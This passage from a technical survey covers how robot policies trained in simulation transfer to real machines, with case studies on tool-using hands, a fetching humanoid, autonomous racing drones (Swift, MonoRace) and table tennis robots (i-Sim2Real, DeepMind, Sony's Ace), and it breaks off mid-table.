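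Ordinary demonstrations show a task going well, so a policy trained on them has no example to follow once it has knocked a can sideways. Jiang and colleagues ran each policy in the rebuilt scene and returned each failure to a random moment when the task was still possible. A conventional motion planner then completed the task from there, and the recording became a new demonstration. This kind of data is hard to collect on a real robot because someone would have to put every object back exactly where it was just before the failure.

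Training began with 100 demonstrations per task, and each of four further rounds added 100 corrective ones. For comparison, other policies received additional ordinary demonstrations instead. The averages below cover four tasks, including stacking cans and placing a bottle on a box.

| Round | Simulation, corrective | Real arm, corrective | Real arm, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 30% |
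| 2 | 46% | 38.75% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 47.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 65% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| 5 | 75% | 63.75% | 55% |

Success on the real arm more than doubled, while the performance gap grew from 5 to about 11 percentage points. The advantage over ordinary demonstrations is less certain, because each real average comes from 40 trials with half marks for partial success, and the final difference amounts to three or four successes. However, the corrective policies were ahead on all four tasks in every round after the first.

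Engineers can also change the robot. Hughes trained a policy with a rigid simulated gripper, then used a flexible one in the real trials, where the table was 6 millimetres higher than in the simulator. The flexible gripper lifted more objects than the rigid one and cut the share of trials with a safety stop from 53.3% to 16.7%. A flexible finger can bend if it touches the table too early, whereas a rigid one presses down harder. The change widened the reality gap, because the simulator was now wrong about the gripper as well as the table, but the added error was harmless.

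### Walking and hammering

These methods all assume that a simulator can model handled objects well enough to be worth correcting. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, doubts that this is true for most useful tasks. Lee contrasts walking with hammering. The company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation, and the policy worked on the real robot without changes. Lee explains this with a remark by Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, that "the floor doesn't do anything."

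A hammer can twist or slip in a robot's hand, so the simulator has to get the forces and friction right at every point of contact. If it is slightly wrong, the policy may learn a technique that works only in simulation. Lee thinks most valuable robot work is more like hammering than walking, and gives a rope, a half-full glass of wine and a balloon as examples of objects that nobody can simulate accurately enough for training. If Lee is right, companies would have to pay people to demonstrate tasks or let robots learn on the job, both of which are slow and expensive.

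Lee's article illustrates hammering with a 2017 video in which a simulated hand trained by reinforcement learning grips a hammer awkwardly. The video shows a policy that learned a poor grip, not a good grip that failed to transfer to a physical hand.

A robot has since hammered real nails using a policy trained only in simulation. In *DexMimicAnything*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded 40 hours of people turning and shifting simple blocks and bars in one hand. They adapted the recorded motions to a robot hand and used reinforcement learning to train one policy to reproduce them in simulation. On the real robot, they gave the policy recordings of people using tools it had never handled in training.

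| Task | Successes on the real robot |
| --- | --- |
| Driving a nail | 13 of 15 |
| Tightening a screw with a screwdriver | 13 of 15 |
| Installing a light bulb | 11 of 15 |
| Pulling out a nail | 10 of 15 |
| Watering with a spray bottle | 9 of 15 |
| Tightening a screw with a T-handle wrench | 8 of 15 |

The policy controlled only the robot's fingers. The arm swung the hammer by following the recorded path of a person's wrist, and a motion-capture system tracked the tool. But the fingers had to keep hold of the tool as the forces on it changed, which Lee considers hard to simulate. In simulated tests, replaying the recorded finger movements without a policy never succeeded.

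Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*, used less human input. They trained a policy on tools with randomly combined handles and heads, and gave it only the tool's intended path, taken from a video of a person, so it had to work out the finger movements itself. In 120 real runs with 12 unfamiliar tools, it did better with a 36-gram hammer than with a 331-gram mallet, and thin tools were also difficult. The cameras lost track of the tool in 44% of the failures, while drops and incomplete turns in the hand made up 53%. The researchers measured how much of the path the tool followed, not whether the task was completed, and they warn that the policy may not complete tasks that need a lot of force. This fits Lee's concern about hammering better than the results from *DexMimicAnything* do.

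A simulator does not always have to model contact precisely. *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an arm using a policy trained in simulation pulled a tight-fitting, star-shaped peg out of its hole in 20 of 20 real trials. The arm took about two seconds each time and changed direction 49 times on average, so it seems to have wriggled the peg free by reacting to the forces it met.

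In 2018, Chebotar and colleagues had already trained a robot arm to swing a peg hanging from a rope, one of the objects on Lee's list. Their simulated rope was good enough to train on, although they needed six real runs to correct the simulator, and swinging a rope is much easier than tying a knot in it.

### A humanoid trained in 150,000 virtual scenes

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, using about 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and no real data. The policy uses images from cameras on the head and wrist to set the walking speed, body height, and movements of the waist, right arm and gripper. A separate controller, trained beforehand, moves the legs.

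Training had two stages. A hand-written program first fetched the bowl once in each scene, using exact positions from the simulator, and the policy learned to imitate it. Success in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, but 150,000 brought no further improvement because the program's switch from walking to reaching depended on information the policy did not have. The policy often switched at the wrong moment and grabbed at the bowl from too far away.

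The second stage was reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for picking up the bowl and 0 otherwise. The simulator started eight attempts from exactly the same situation, which nobody could do on a real robot, and the algorithm favoured the actions from the successful ones. This stage works only if the policy already succeeds fairly often, because if all eight attempts fail, the algorithm has no successful actions to favour. Starting from the policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations, it raised the success rate only from 40% to 42%.

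| Training | Simulation (100 trials) | Real robot (30 trials) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 67% | 56.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% |

The gap is about 10 points in both rows. The improvement on the real robot, from 17 successes to 22, could be chance, but it matches the improvement in simulation.

The choice of pretrained network for processing camera images and the form of the policy's output were both critical. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced the network with another widely used one, success after imitation fell to 42% in simulation and to zero in ten real trials. When the policy output absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current position, success fell to 45% in simulation and zero on the real robot. In both cases, complete failure on the real robot could not have been predicted from the simulated success rate alone.

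The robot's skill is narrow, though. A bowl is rigid and stays still until the robot touches it, so it is more like Lee's floor than a rope. A policy trained on many kinds of object reached 62% in simulation and was noticeably less reliable on the real robot than the bowl policy.

### How far handling has come

Other recent results vary widely. In *HUMANO* (2026), the best of three policies trained on simulated demonstrations averaged 72.5% in simulation and 45% on a real humanoid, on tasks such as pushing a chair and putting a banana on a tray. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports 21 successes in 24 preliminary trials on two real arms, using a policy that receives the scene's geometry directly.

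Robots can now learn to handle objects in simulation, but handling transfers to physical machines much less reliably than walking. ANYmal covered kilometres without a fall, while the humanoid in *FetchMan* failed to fetch about one bowl in four. The floor's stillness is probably only part of the reason, since ANYmal also crossed mud and moss, which give way underfoot, after training on rigid ground. A walking robot can often correct a foot placement that is a few centimetres off with its next step, whereas a hand that closes a few centimetres from a handle misses it, and may not get another try if it drops the tool.

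Lee's point about cost is also only partly right. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real demonstrations per task succeeded 46.7% of the time. With 100 simulated demonstrations it reached 43.3%, and with 800 it reached 66.7%, so using more simulated demonstrations made up for their lower accuracy. But people still had to supply the movements for the hammering robot. When Yang and colleagues increased their recordings from 1 hour to 40, success in simulation with unfamiliar tools rose from 11.4% to 69.7%, and it was still rising when they had used all the recordings.

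## Racing drones that beat human champions

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a racing drone called Swift that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its builders had used real flights to train residual models that corrected their simulator.

### The track, the sensors and the policy

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from the onboard camera in a headset. Swift's races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. A professional pilot designed the track, which had seven square gates in a space 30 by 30 metres and 8 metres high. Each race was three laps of 75 metres. The hardest part was the split S, where the drone passes through one gate, rolls over and dives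 back through another.

Swift weighed 870 grams, and its propellers could lift about four times that. During races, it used only the sensors and computer on board. A tracking camera with an inertial sensor estimated how the drone was moving by following visual features from image to image. Errors in these estimates build up over time. To correct them, a neural network found the corners of the gates in the images, and a program compared the corners with a map of the track. A Kalman filter, which weights each measurement by how reliable it is, combined the motion estimates and the gate measurements into one estimate of position.

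The policy is a small neural network with two layers of 128 neurons each. It receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners, and 4 for the policy's previous command. It outputs the total thrust and a target rotation speed around each of the drone's three axes. Human pilots give the same kind of command with their control sticks. A standard flight controller then converts these into motor commands, which the simulator predicts with less than 1% error.

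Most of the reward is for progress towards the next gate. Some is for smooth commands and for keeping the gate in view, because the position estimate is more accurate when the camera can see a gate. The penalty for a crash is 5 points. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated 100 drones at once for a total of 100 million time steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Each attempt started at a random gate. Unlike OpenAI with its robot hand, they did not randomize the simulated physics.

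### Why small errors matter more at racing speed

Feedback can make up for many of the simulator's errors when a drone flies slowly. A racing drone often flies close to full thrust, so if it sinks too far, it may have no thrust left to correct the error. According to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), perception, position estimates, planning and control must also work together closely when a drone flies at its limits.

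Battery voltage is one source of error because it falls when the motors draw a lot of power, and the same command then turns the propellers more slowly. Lift is proportional to the square of propeller speed, so propellers that turn 5% too slowly produce about 10% less lift. At Swift's full thrust of 35 newtons, this would reduce its acceleration by almost 4 m/s². If nothing corrected the error for half a second, the drone would end up half a metre off its path. The simulator therefore includes a battery model that computes the voltage from the power the motors are using.

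Kaufmann and colleagues could not easily derive the aerodynamic forces on the drone from basic physics, so they fitted a formula to measurements from real flights on the race track. They chose a polynomial in the drone's speed and propeller speeds because a neural network would have slowed down training.

Fast flight also worsens the position estimate, because motion blur makes the tracking camera lose the features it was following. The gate detector takes 40 milliseconds to process an image, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time. If the estimate is 30 centimetres too far to the left, the policy steers 30 centimetres too far to the right. That error might be harmless near the centre of a gate, but the fastest route often passes close to the edge.

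### Learning the simulator's errors

A residual model predicts the difference between the simulator and the real machine:

s_{t+1} ≈ f_sim(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the drone at time t, a_t is the command, f_sim is the simulator's prediction of the next state, and r is the learned correction. ANYmal's actuator network also learned from real data, but it replaced the equations for the motors instead of correcting them. Some later humanoid projects learned the correction as a change to the robot's actions.

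To collect data, the team made three flights of three laps each around the real track, about 50 seconds of flying in total. Motion-capture cameras measured the drone's true position, and the policy used these measurements to fly. The drone also recorded position estimates from its own sensors. The team could then compare the real accelerations with the simulator's predictions, and the drone's estimates with its true position.

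For the dynamics, the program takes any state and thrust command, finds the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded ones, and averages the simulator's acceleration errors at those moments.

Suppose the drone is climbing at 3 m/s, and the simulator predicts an upward acceleration of 12 m/s². At the five most similar recorded moments, the real acceleration differed from the prediction by −1.2, −0.8, −1.1, −0.9 and −1.0 m/s², an average of −1.0. With an invented time step of 0.02 seconds, the climbing speed after one step is:

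- without the correction, 3 + 0.02 × 12 = 3.24 m/s
- with the correction, 3 + 0.02 × (12 − 1) = 3.22 m/s

The difference is only 2 centimetres per second. But if the same error lasted for half a second, the real drone would be about 13 centimetres lower and climbing 50 centimetres per second more slowly than the uncorrected simulator predicted.

Perception errors varied randomly, while dynamics errors were mostly the same whenever the drone was in a similar state, so perception needed a different kind of model. Kaufmann and colleagues used Gaussian processes, statistical models that can generate many plausible error curves instead of one best guess. They fitted nine of these models to the components of position, velocity and orientation. In the corrected simulator, the policy receives the true state plus an error drawn from these models.

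The simulated errors also have to be consistent over time, because real drift can keep the estimate wrong in the same direction all the way to a gate. Independent noise at each time step would mostly cancel out, since it pushes the drone left one moment and right the next.

With both corrections in place, the team fine-tuned the policy in the simulator for another 20 million steps, which would take about ten minutes at the original speed. They then tried a second round with new real flights and new corrections. In simulation, the policies from the two rounds differed by only about 0.02 seconds in lap time and 9 centimetres in distance from the gate centres. One round of the outer loop seems to have been enough for this track, whereas Chebotar and colleagues needed two corrections before their arm could insert the peg.

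### Flying without the corrections

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives, but only in simulation. The first was a policy trained in a simple simulator with perfect position estimates. The second was trained the same way, but with domain randomization. The third used no learning. A program computed the fastest path in advance, and a conventional controller followed it.

Swift and the three alternatives could all complete the track in the simple simulator, where the precomputed path was fastest. When the team added realistic aerodynamics, realistic errors in the position estimate, or both, none of the alternatives completed a lap. Swift finished in every case and was only slightly slower.

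This test favoured Swift, which had trained on the kind of position errors used in the test. The researchers acknowledge that this was not entirely fair, so they also gave the alternatives the model of those errors. All three then got further around the track, but Swift was still the only one that finished reliably. The results show that the corrections help when the test resembles the recorded flights, but not how well a more carefully designed form of randomization would have worked on a real drone.

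### Fifteen wins and ten defeats

The human pilots were Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; Thomas Bitmatta, who had twice won another international title; and Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion. They had a week to practise on the track. Their drones had the same weight, shape and motors as Swift, but carried ballast in place of its computer and tracking camera.

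| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best race time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than Vanover's. In practice and races combined, its median lap took 5.52 seconds, compared with 5.76 to 6.80 for the three pilots. Swift won 15 of 25 races, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 39% to 79%, so the evidence that it would usually win is weaker than the evidence for its speed.

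Of Swift's ten defeats, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the other drone, and two from flying more slowly than its opponent. The policy's inputs and reward did not include an opponent, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift also could not recover from a crash, while the human pilots could carry on if their drones still worked.

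Much of Swift's advantage came at the start, where it took off 120 milliseconds earlier than the pilots on average, and in tight turns. Some of this was due to its hardware. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and its inertial sensor measured accelerations that a pilot on the ground cannot feel. The pilots had better cameras, though, with 120 images per second to Swift's 30.

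The residual models were specific to one drone on one track. A new track would need new flights and, with this method, another motion-capture system. The perception system also depended on the hangar looking as it had during training, so a change in the lighting could make it fail.

### Abu Dhabi without motion capture

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held a competition that ruled out much of this preparation. The organizers chose the hall, built the track and supplied the drones. Teams could not use external tracking at any stage or measure the track precisely. Each drone had an inertial sensor and a single camera that recorded images row by row, so fast movement distorted them.

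A team from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) won the main time trial and the knockout tournament against human pilots. Its system, described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), flew two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, and reached 28.2 metres per second.

| | Swift | MonoRace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras | Stereo tracking camera, 30 images per second | One camera, 90 images per second |
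| Motion capture | For collecting training data | None |
| Policy network | 2 layers of 128 neurons | 3 layers of 64 neurons |
| Policy output | Total thrust and turning speeds | A command for each motor |
| Where the policy runs | Onboard computer | Flight controller, 500 times a second |
| Correction for simulator errors | Two residual models | Domain randomization |
| Top speed | About 22 m/s | 28.2 m/s |

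MonoRace finished its first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its human opponents did not record a time. It won the final, for which neither drone has a recorded time. The tournament therefore gives no direct comparison of finishing times, but two human pilots who raced each other in another heat took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds.

MonoRace succeeded without residual models. Bahnam and colleagues at TU Delft fitted the simulator's basic parameters to data from fast flights, then varied every parameter in training. For most policies, they varied most parameters by 40% or 50%. Their success seems to contradict the simulated comparison in which a policy trained with domain randomization failed to complete a lap. One likely reason for the difference is that Kaufmann and colleagues randomized an idealized simulator, while Bahnam's team randomized around measured values and included extra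 aerodynamic effects that matter at high speed. On MonoRace's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds mostly stayed within 30% of the simulator's nominal values, and the drone remained stable when they went beyond that.

### Faster policies and more crashes

The team trained several policies during the competition and named each after its best time on the real track. M23, the most cautious, completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from development or hardware problems. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of seven flights. M16, the fastest, was trained from M17 with narrower randomization ranges for many parameters. Its speed fits the concern that wide randomization makes policies cautious, but the slower policies also had rewards that discouraged high speed, so randomization may not explain the difference.

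Real finishing times were close to the simulated averages. Crash rates were harder to predict because some real crashes were caused by errors in the camera's position estimates, which the simulator did not model. An engineer could therefore use the simulator to choose a fast policy but needed real flights to measure how often it crashed.

In those flights, an early policy overheated the motors by repeatedly switching them between minimum and maximum power. Bahnam and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for large, sudden changes in the motor commands.

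Sharp turns and vibration also pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Its readings became wildly wrong, the position estimate failed, and the drone crashed. The simulator's physics model was accurate enough to correct the sensor, so the team used its equations to calculate what the acceleration should be. If the sensor disagreed by more than 22 m/s², the drone used the calculated value instead. M17 completed two of four flights before this change and all three afterwards.

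The camera mount was flexible, so a crash or repair could change the camera's angle. An error of 2 degrees makes a gate 10 metres away appear about 35 centimetres from its true position. After each crash or repair, the team flew a lap with a safer policy and compared the gates in the images with where the map and position estimate placed them. A program then searched for the camera angles that gave the best overlap. In one test on real flight data, 40 search steps brought the estimated angles to within about 1 degree of a separate calibration. The team could therefore correct the system after each flight without knowing the drone's true position.

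The gate-detection network trained mostly on artificial images, with about seven for every real one. These showed gates against random backgrounds, with varied colours, lighting and blur. On the original drones, the camera cable sometimes touched other electronics and corrupted the images. The drone still completed both laps of one flight with half its images corrupted, but it crashed in another with 75% corrupted.

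MonoRace still depended on knowing the track, because it used the gates' known locations and sizes to estimate its position. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* nonetheless describes it as flying without a preloaded map. The vision system also relied on the gates being rectangular. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, MonoRace flew into a slower competitor because it could not detect other drones, and finished third.

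### Opponents and unfamiliar tracks in 2026

The same TU Delft laboratory won the multi-drone race at the next Abu Dhabi championship in January 2026, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, flew the fastest autonomous lap. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* gives the lap time as 12.032 seconds, with the TU Delft drone second at 12.832 seconds.

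Minchan Kim, a South Korean world champion, won that year's main contest between humans and AI, beating TII's drone in a best-of-nine final. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, writes that Kim knew the course by heart and waited for the drone to make a mistake. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the score was tied at four wins each before the last race, in which the drone clipped a gate and failed to recover. Swift had also lost four of its races by hitting a gate, so AI drones still had this weakness in 2026. Kim's 5–4 win was too close to show which of the two was better overall.

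Researchers have also tried to replace the hand-designed steps between the camera and the policy. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that maps pixel-level input to motor commands. The system includes a world model, a network that learns to predict how the drone's situation will change. During training, this network also learns to reconstruct exact information available only in the simulator, much as ANYmal's student policy learned to reconstruct its teacher's summary of the terrain. SkyDreamer runs entirely on board and needs no separate calibration of the camera's position and angle, so engineers can move it to another drone without retraining.

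The AI Grand Prix, a contest founded by the US defence company Anduril, removed another advantage by not telling teams exactly where the gates would be. All teams used identical drones with a single camera and no satellite positioning. About 3,000 teams entered, and 15 reached the semifinal in California. The Czech journalist Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that one team's drone took off at full speed and crashed into the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys programmed its drone to find one gate, fly through it carefully and only then look for the next. One of the team's founders compared the flight to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat, but the team placed ninth and reached the final.

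## Table tennis robots that improved by playing people

The racing drones could ignore their opponents because the gates stayed in place. A table tennis robot has to return shots that another player chooses, so its simulator needs a model of how people play. The best way to build that model is to watch people play against the robot, but an untrained robot cannot return the ball, and training it requires the model.

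In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) got around this problem with a method called Iterative-Sim-to-Real. They started with a crude model of a person hitting balls across an empty table, trained a policy on it, and had the person play with the resulting robot. They used recordings of that play to improve the model for the next round of training. The method corrects the simulated person in a loop similar to the one Chebotar and colleagues had used to correct the physical parameters of their simulator.

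### Sixteen numbers for a player

The robot was an industrial arm on two motorized rails, with eight joints counting the rails. Two cameras tracked the ball. Seventy-five times a second, a neural network with 976 weights received the positions of the ball and joints, along with the seven previous sets of readings, and output a speed for each joint. The human and the robot worked together to keep the rally going.

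To model a player, the team recorded the person's shots and worked out how each ball had left the racket. A program searched for the starting position and velocity whose simulated flight best matched the recording up to the first bounce. The simulated ball has an acceleration of

a = g − K|v|v, where K = C_d ρ A / (2m)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the ball's velocity, C_d is its drag coefficient, ρ is the density of air, A is the ball's cross-sectional area and m is its mass. The team's values give K ≈ 0.14 per metre, so drag slows a ball moving at 6 m/s by about 5 m/s², or about half of g. The model leaves out spin because the team could not measure it well enough.

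After removing outliers, the program keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. This gives six numbers for the starting position, six for the velocity and four for the landing point on the robot's side. During training, the simulator picks values at random between these limits and launches a ball. The policy earns reward for hitting it back so that a partner could easily return it. Each attempt is a single ball, and its launch does not depend on where the robot sent the previous one, so the simulated person never reacts to the robot.

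The full procedure for one player was:

1. The player lobs balls over the net with no robot present, and the program builds the first model.
2. The policy trains from scratch in simulation for 30,000 to 45,000 updates.
3. The player rallies with the real robot for about two hours while the policy continues to train on it. This fine-tuning consists of only 60 or 70 updates.
4. The program adds the player's new shots to the recordings and recalculates the 16 numbers.
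5. The fine-tuned policy returns to the simulator for 5,000 updates with the new model, and then goes back to step 3.

Three rounds of real play took about six hours. The learning algorithm was an evolution strategy, which moves a single network's weights towards the random changes that scored best. It tried 200 changes per update in simulation but only five on the real robot, where a person had to hit every ball.

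The players' shots changed once they had a robot to play with. These are the limits for one intermediate player, in metres per second:

| Recordings | Forward speed | Vertical speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No robot | 3.97 to 6.38 | 0.88 to 2.84 |
| After one round with the robot | 3.52 to 8.05 | −1.14 to 2.84 |
| After two rounds | 2.74 to 8.82 | −1.27 to 3.07 |

In the first model of all five players, the ball always left the racket moving upwards. When the players had a real return to hit, they sometimes hit it downwards, which the policy had not been trained to handle in the first simulator.

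Abeyruwan and colleagues think the method would also suit a robot that has to cross a busy hallway. Engineers would first record people walking there without the robot, then update the model as people began to step around the robot.

### Simulating the delays

The model of the player was not enough by itself. The team also had to simulate the delays in the real system, which they measured:

| Delay | Average |
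| --- | --- |
| Before the policy receives the ball's position | 40 ms |
| Before it receives the arm's joint angles | 29 ms |
| Before it receives the positions of the rails | 33 ms |
| Before the arm carries out a command | 71 ms |
| Before the rails carry out a command | 64.5 ms |

For each simulated ball, the program drew new delays from bell curves around these averages and kept them fixed for the whole attempt. When the team left the delays out, transfer to the real robot failed completely. They report no success rates for this comparison, but the size of the delays makes the failure plausible. The policy receives the ball's position 40 milliseconds late, and the arm responds 71 milliseconds after the command. A ball moving at 6 m/s travels about 67 centimetres in that combined time, so a policy trained without delays would swing far too late.

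Peng and colleagues' arm still succeeded in some real trials after training with a fixed time between commands, probably because a puck stays in place on the table until the arm reaches it.

### Longer rallies for four of the five players

Five people who were not professional players tested the method, and four of them were among the paper's authors. Each person trained three main policies, which differed in the model used in simulation and in the amount of real training:

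| Policy | Model of the player in simulation | Real training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated | Updated after each of the first two rounds of play | About 6 hours |
| Single-round | Shots recorded without a robot | About 6 hours |
| Oracle | The last model used to train the iterated policy | 35% of that time |

The players tried the policies in random order without knowing which was which. This matters because the researchers had an interest in the result, and because players can make any policy look better as they practise. The averages are somewhat inflated because they cover only the 50 longest of up to 60 rallies with each policy, but the same rule applied to every policy.

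Rallies with the iterated policies averaged 22 hits, counting both the human's and the robot's, and the longest reached 150. They were about 70% longer than rallies with the single-round policies for the two beginners and 175% longer for the two intermediate players. For the advanced player, the single-round policy did much better than the iterated one, so across all five players, rallies with the iterated policies were only about 9% longer on average.

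Abeyruwan and colleagues suspect that the advanced player's first simulated policy happened to transfer unusually well, but could not explain the result. They ran the full training procedure only once for each player, so luck in training could account for some of the differences, including the favourable ones. They also assigned skill levels by the length of each person's rallies in these same tests.

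The advantage was clearer when two new partners played with each policy. The iterated policies kept about 70% of their performance on average, compared with about 30% for the single-round policies, and this time the advanced player's iterated policy also outperformed its single-round counterpart. Six hours of real training with one person may have made the single-round policies too dependent on that person's shots.

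For the beginners and intermediate players, the oracle policy did about as well as the iterated one after roughly a third as much real-world training. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the better model of the player, and little from the extra rounds of simulated training. An engineer who had the final model at the start could skip the loop, but building that model requires recording people's shots against a robot that can already rally.

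Rallies on the real robot also became noticeably shorter after both the second and third rounds of simulated training, and fine-tuning then had to make up the loss. By then the simulator had a better model of the person, but its errors in modeling the robot remained, and the policy probably lost some of what it had learned on the hardware.

### Fifty opponents and no real training

Several members of the same team then built a robot that could play competitively (*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024). The group, at Google DeepMind, trained every policy entirely in simulation because six hours of fine-tuning per partner was too slow for a robot that needed many complex skills. One person also plays a narrow range of shots in a session, so a policy trained on the real robot tended to forget how to return others.

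Without training on the real robot to compensate for its errors, the simulator had to be more accurate. The team measured how each joint responded, added spin to the simulated ball and represented the paddle's rubber with springs and dampers. No single set of contact settings fitted the rubber, so the simulator switched settings according to the ball's spin. A ball with topspin, which rotates forwards and dips in flight, bounced off the rubber quite differently from one with underspin, which rotates backwards. The team also chose a paddle with short rubber pimples because they found the smooth rubber on advanced players' paddles extremely hard to model.

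D'Ambrosio and colleagues also changed the model of human play. The earlier method drew each part of a shot independently, which can produce shots that nobody plays. Suppose people hit either slow, high balls (3 m/s forwards and 3 m/s upwards) or fast, flat ones (8 m/s forwards and 0 m/s upwards). The earlier method could then produce a ball that moves at 8 m/s forwards and 3 m/s upwards, and the policy would waste training on it. D'Ambrosio and colleagues instead stored whole shots, each with its starting position, velocity and spin. The simulator picked one of these and changed it slightly.

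The first recordings, 40 minutes of play between people and 480 shots from a ball-throwing machine, gave about 2,600 starting states. The team trained policies to return these shots, let people play against the robot, and added the new shots to the collection. They repeated this seven times for rallies and twice for serves, over three months and with more than 50 opponents. The final collection had 14,241 rally shots and 3,369 serves, and mirror images doubled the number of rally shots. In simulation, the robot faced more of the types of shot it returned less often.

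As the robot improved, its human opponents played more difficult shots, which raised the difficulty of training much as ANYmal's terrain curriculum did. Performance was still improving after the seventh cycle.

This method gathers only the shots that people play against the robot. Of the 1,174 fast balls in the rally data, 838 came from the first recordings and the first cycle. The next four cycles added about 3,350 shots, but only 79 were fast. The team tried and failed to train a specialist for fast balls, partly because they had too few examples, and fast balls remained one of the robot's weaknesses.

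### Choosing between 17 skills

D'Ambrosio and colleagues trained 17 small policies, 13 for rallies and four for serves. Each handled one skill, such as hitting a fast forehand to the left or returning a serve with underspin. With separate policies, the team could add a skill without retesting the old ones or risking the damage that further training of one large network might cause.

A separate controller chose a skill each time the opponent hit the ball. For rallies, it first decided between forehand and backhand, then checked tables of how well each suitable skill had returned similar balls. The tables came mostly from simulation, so four researchers played against the robot to correct them, with 91 to 257 real shots per skill. During a match, the controller also shifted towards the skills that were working against that opponent.

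Simulated return rates poorly predicted which skill would do best in matches. Of the 13 rally skills, the one with the highest rate in simulation (73%) landed only 33% of its shots on the table in matches, while the one with the lowest (58%) landed 59%. The comparison is rough because the controller used the skills on different balls, and opponents trying to win played more difficult shots than those in the simulator.

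### Thirteen wins in 29 matches

The robot played 29 people from outside the research team. A professional coach, also an author of the paper, had rated their skill beforehand. Each match had three games.

| Opponents | Matches won by the robot | Points won by the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate players | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced players and above | 0% | 34% |

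The robot won 13 matches, or 45%. Some of the rules helped it. The human always served because the robot could not, but neither side could win or lose a point on the serve. If the robot's safety system stopped it, nobody scored. The opponents also had to use an unfamiliar paddle with short pimples and lights for motion capture.

In a smaller test of five other matches, people could score with their serves, and the robot won only one match. It often missed serves with underspin, which stay low after the bounce, because a safety rule kept its paddle away from the table. In tests before the study, the program that classified spin had recognized only 40% of underspin serves.

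The opponents learned too. The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, but the more skilled players then started to find its weaknesses. People who mentioned underspin in their comments on the second and third games were more likely to have won. The robot also adapted its choice of skills, and it did better against intermediate players in the third game than in the second.

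### Ace against elite players and professionals

Sony designed almost every part of its table tennis robot, Ace, for speed. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports a total delay of 20.2 milliseconds between seeing and acting, compared with about 100 milliseconds for DeepMind's robot. Nine cameras locate the ball, and three more systems measure its spin using sensors that register only changes in brightness. The custom-built arm has eight joints.

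The policies for rallies train entirely in simulation and transfer to the robot without fine-tuning. According to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, the simulated shots start from recordings of human play, as DeepMind's did. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow, and training uses its estimates to improve the policy. The critic receives exact information from the simulator, while the policy receives only the kind of sensor data the real robot has. The real robot does not need the critic, which, unlike ANYmal's teacher, gives the policy no actions to copy.

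In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week (Walia, 2026, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*). Ace won three of its five matches against them. It lost both matches against the professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, but won one game, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

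Ace handled spin much better than DeepMind's robot. It returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, according to Sony AI (2026), whereas DeepMind's robot returned 60% of topspin balls at about 80 radians per second. Ace could also serve, and won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who won eight from theirs.

In December 2025, Ace beat two more elite players and one of two professionals. These figures cover only players who were new to Ace. Sony AI also lists two elite players at the tournament who had faced the robot before. Their results would better show whether people can learn to beat it.

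Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports nine sessions between February and April 2026 against eight professionals, none of whom had played Ace before their first listed session. Each match was the best of three games.

| Date | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 February | Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
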